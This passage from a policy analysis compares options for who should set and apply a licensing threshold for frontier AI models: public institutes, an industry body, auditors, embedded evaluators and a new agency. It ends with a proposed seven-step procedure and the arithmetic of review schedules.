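Thomas also suggests protections for the body. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, as they do at FINRA, where the split is 12 to 10. New independent members would need majority support from both groups. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, and those companies would pass the charge on to their customers. A charge of 0.1% on $100 billion of computing would raise $100 million a year, ten times CAISSI's budget, and no single developer could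 threaten to withdraw the money.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, co-written by a former chief AI officer of the NSA, goes further on funding. It argues that no money from AI companies should influence the definition of "safe" or "tested", and that they should pay for shared testing equipment instead. It compares companies that fund their own evaluators with the bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Thomas' charge would still be suspect by this standard, because AI companies would be among the largest payers, but it would be much safer than direct contributions.

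The Council on Foreign Relations also warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that America's allies may not accept standards from a US industry body.

Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI's staff. Even in July, before the reports about White House influence, he assumed that any supervisor would be under political control, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. He therefore relies on the private board for independence. But the board can't protect the threshold from politics if the supervisor sets it, so the law would need to require the supervisor to give public reasons for the threshold and allow challenges in court.

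Federal control may also grow over time. The Cato Institute (2026) describes how the SEC took authority from FINRA, with the government increasingly setting the rules while the private body did much of the daily work. A similar shift in AI licensing would suit those who fear capture by industry, but it would erode the independence Thomas hoped to gain.

### Private auditors and embedded evaluators

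An auditor is an outside firm that checks whether a company has done what it promised or what the law requires. Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire one. Under an early version of California's SB 813, the state would have designated private organisations that could certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, as of December 2026 California would soon begin designating and overseeing organisations that verify AI risks. This oversight gives someone other than the client the power to reject a careless auditor.

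The White House accord of 29 September relies on auditors too, but leaves the choice to the companies. The Cato Institute, which calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, lists its four promises:

- Each company will have robust internal controls to monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
- It will give an internal team the power to put the controls into practice.
- It will hire an external auditor to assess whether it has kept these two promises.
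- It will have an independent committee of its board oversee the internal team and review the auditor's reports.

The Cato Institute likes the freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence. It thinks the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that publicly made these promises and broke them. But it asks who would decide whether controls are "robust", and what would happen to a new developer that hadn't signed.

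These audits won't necessarily help anyone set a threshold. An auditor could confirm that a company tests every model for hacking ability, but not record the scores or judge whether the tests were hard enough. To make the audits useful, a law would have to require auditors to check training compute, elicitation and unfavourable results, and to send their findings to the regulator.

Evaluators working inside the company could learn much more than outside testers. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to having such evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Depending on their terms, these evaluators could see forecasts, abandoned training runs and results the company chose not to publish. Outside testers can't learn most of this by using a finished model.

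However, the companies control that access. The Associated Press notes that they can limit what evaluators see and do without their evaluations. An evaluator who expects to lose access after a critical report may soften the report or not publish it. Ramzanali and Lenhart see the same danger in Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

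A licensing law could remove much of this pressure. The regulator could choose the evaluator from an approved list, pay it from a levy on the whole industry, and forbid the developer to end the evaluator's access without permission. The evaluator would also need the right to tell the regulator about anything relevant to the threshold. No such law backs the September pledges, so they will hold only as long as the companies choose to keep them.

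Better access wouldn't solve every measurement problem. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. If an agent books the correct flight but makes a serious mistake on the way, a test that checks only the booking will miss the mistake. An auditor therefore needs records of each step the agent took, and enough staff to read them.

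### A new expert agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an agency with its own technical and legal experts. They compare US technology policy to badly maintained software, where programmers keep adding quick fixes until the next feature becomes very hard to build. They see AI bills, state laws and executive orders as additions to a regulatory system that doesn't exist, and call the result "regulatory debt".

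Their agency would enforce rules on competition and data protection as well as safety testing and transparency. They argue that a law covering only a few frontier developers would be incomplete, because AI companies depend on cloud services, search engines and personal data that Congress never properly regulated. They accept that a narrow law may still be necessary now.

An agency's main advantage in setting a licensing threshold is that it could combine several kinds of authority. Congress could let it compel information, test models, publish proposals and make binding decisions. Its lawyers could defend the definition in court, and its staff would gain experience with each revision. Because it would also deal with competition, it might notice that a low threshold would burden start-ups more than the market leader. But that responsibility could also tempt it to exempt a start-up's dangerous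 model from licensing to keep a competitor in the market.

Thomas calls a new independent agency the "cleanest slate" but also the hardest option to get through Congress, and warns that it could take years to set up. He doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn $1 million a year. Without such salaries, the agency might still recruit people who value public service or want a break from AI companies, though perhaps not enough to test every leading model. It could buy some of the missing expertise from research centres and auditors while still making the decision itself.

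### How the options compare

The table shows the options as they existed or as their supporters proposed them in early December 2026.

| Source | Expertise | Access | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public institutes | Proven in the UK, thinly funded in the US | By agreement with developers | Good from developers, weaker from the government | Already testing | To the government that funds them |
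| EU scientific panel | Covers several kinds of risk | Through the Commission | Members serve in a personal capacity | New and still planning its work | Advises the Commission, which decides |
| Federal research centres | Experienced in AI and cybersecurity | Through the agencies they serve | Good from developers, weak from the Defense Department | Staff exist, but assessment adds a step | To their government sponsors |
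| Hassabis's industry body | Could pay for top engineers | Voluntary, later compulsory | Weak if industry controls the money | Quarterly updates planned | Depends on its federal supervisor |
| Auditors and embedded evaluators | Varies by firm | Potentially the deepest, but mostly up to the company | Weak while the company chooses and pays | Can start under a contract | To the client, unless a law adds a regulator |
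| New agency | Would have to recruit | Compulsory if Congress allows it | Good from developers, exposed to the president | Years to set up | To Congress and the courts |

Public institutes are the best source to start with, because they already test models and don't depend on developers for money. They need compulsory access, and the American one also needs a much larger budget and freedom to publish. Embedded evaluators could supply knowledge that testing misses. An industry body could give useful technical advice, but its members have too direct an interest in the result for it to choose the threshold.

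### A combined procedure

A government could divide the work so that no single source controls both the evidence and the decision. Parts of the following procedure already exist, though no government has combined them all.

1. **The regulator compels the data.** Every developer near or above the current threshold reports its training compute, efficiency gains, forecasts and all relevant test results in a fixed format. The EU can already demand information to check that developers are meeting their duties. A clear power to demand it for revising a threshold is only a proposal.

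2. **Independent experts check and analyse the data.** A public institute repeats a sample of the tests, while a research centre or scientific panel looks for mistakes in the method. The UK institute already tests models with developers' consent, and the EU panel already advises on scientific questions. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed the role for research centres.

3. **The regulator publishes two or three possible thresholds.** For each one, it estimates how many models would need a licence, which developers they belong to, and which known dangerous models would escape. It keeps test questions and other hazardous details secret. Officials often publish estimated effects for ordinary regulations, but no government is known to have done this for a threshold based on dangerous AI capabilities.

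4. **The public and the industry comment.** Developers can criticise each other's evidence, and a public advocate argues for interests that have no lobbyists. US agencies normally invite comments on proposed rules, though the NSA did not do so for its classified threshold. A public advocate for AI thresholds is only an idea.

5. **An accountable body decides and gives reasons.** It explains why it accepted one level of risk over another, and a court can review the decision. The European Commission already has this role for the EU's compute threshold. In the United States, Thomas' supervisor and Ramzanali and Lenhart's agency remain proposals.

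6. **A separate assessor applies the threshold to each model.** A developer can appeal if it disagrees with the result. EU providers can already contest a classification, but the Commission decides those challenges itself. The separation between setting the standard and checking models against it is what the Federation wants for the NSA.

7. **The regulator reviews the threshold on a fixed schedule.** California will require yearly recommendations from 2027, although only the legislature can act on them. Hassabis's quarterly updates to capability tests are a proposal.

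The schedule determines how large a safety margin a compute threshold needs. Suppose analysis takes two months after the data arrive, comments take six weeks and the decision takes another month. The data are then four and a half months old when the new threshold takes effect. If the regulator replaces the threshold once a year, those data are sixteen and a half months old by the time the next threshold takes effect.

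If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it falls about twelvefold over that period. A regulator would have to set the threshold at about 8 × 10^24 operations to keep covering, until the next revision, what 10^26 could do at the start. With a new threshold every six months, the fall would be about fivefold, and 2 × 10^25 would be low enough.

More frequent reviews would spare many harmless models from needing a licence but give staff less time to check the evidence. The regulator could keep the full review yearly and let an institute recommend a temporary change to the threshold whenever a new training method or an alarming test result appeared. The change should expire after a few months unless the accountable body confirmed it through the full procedure.
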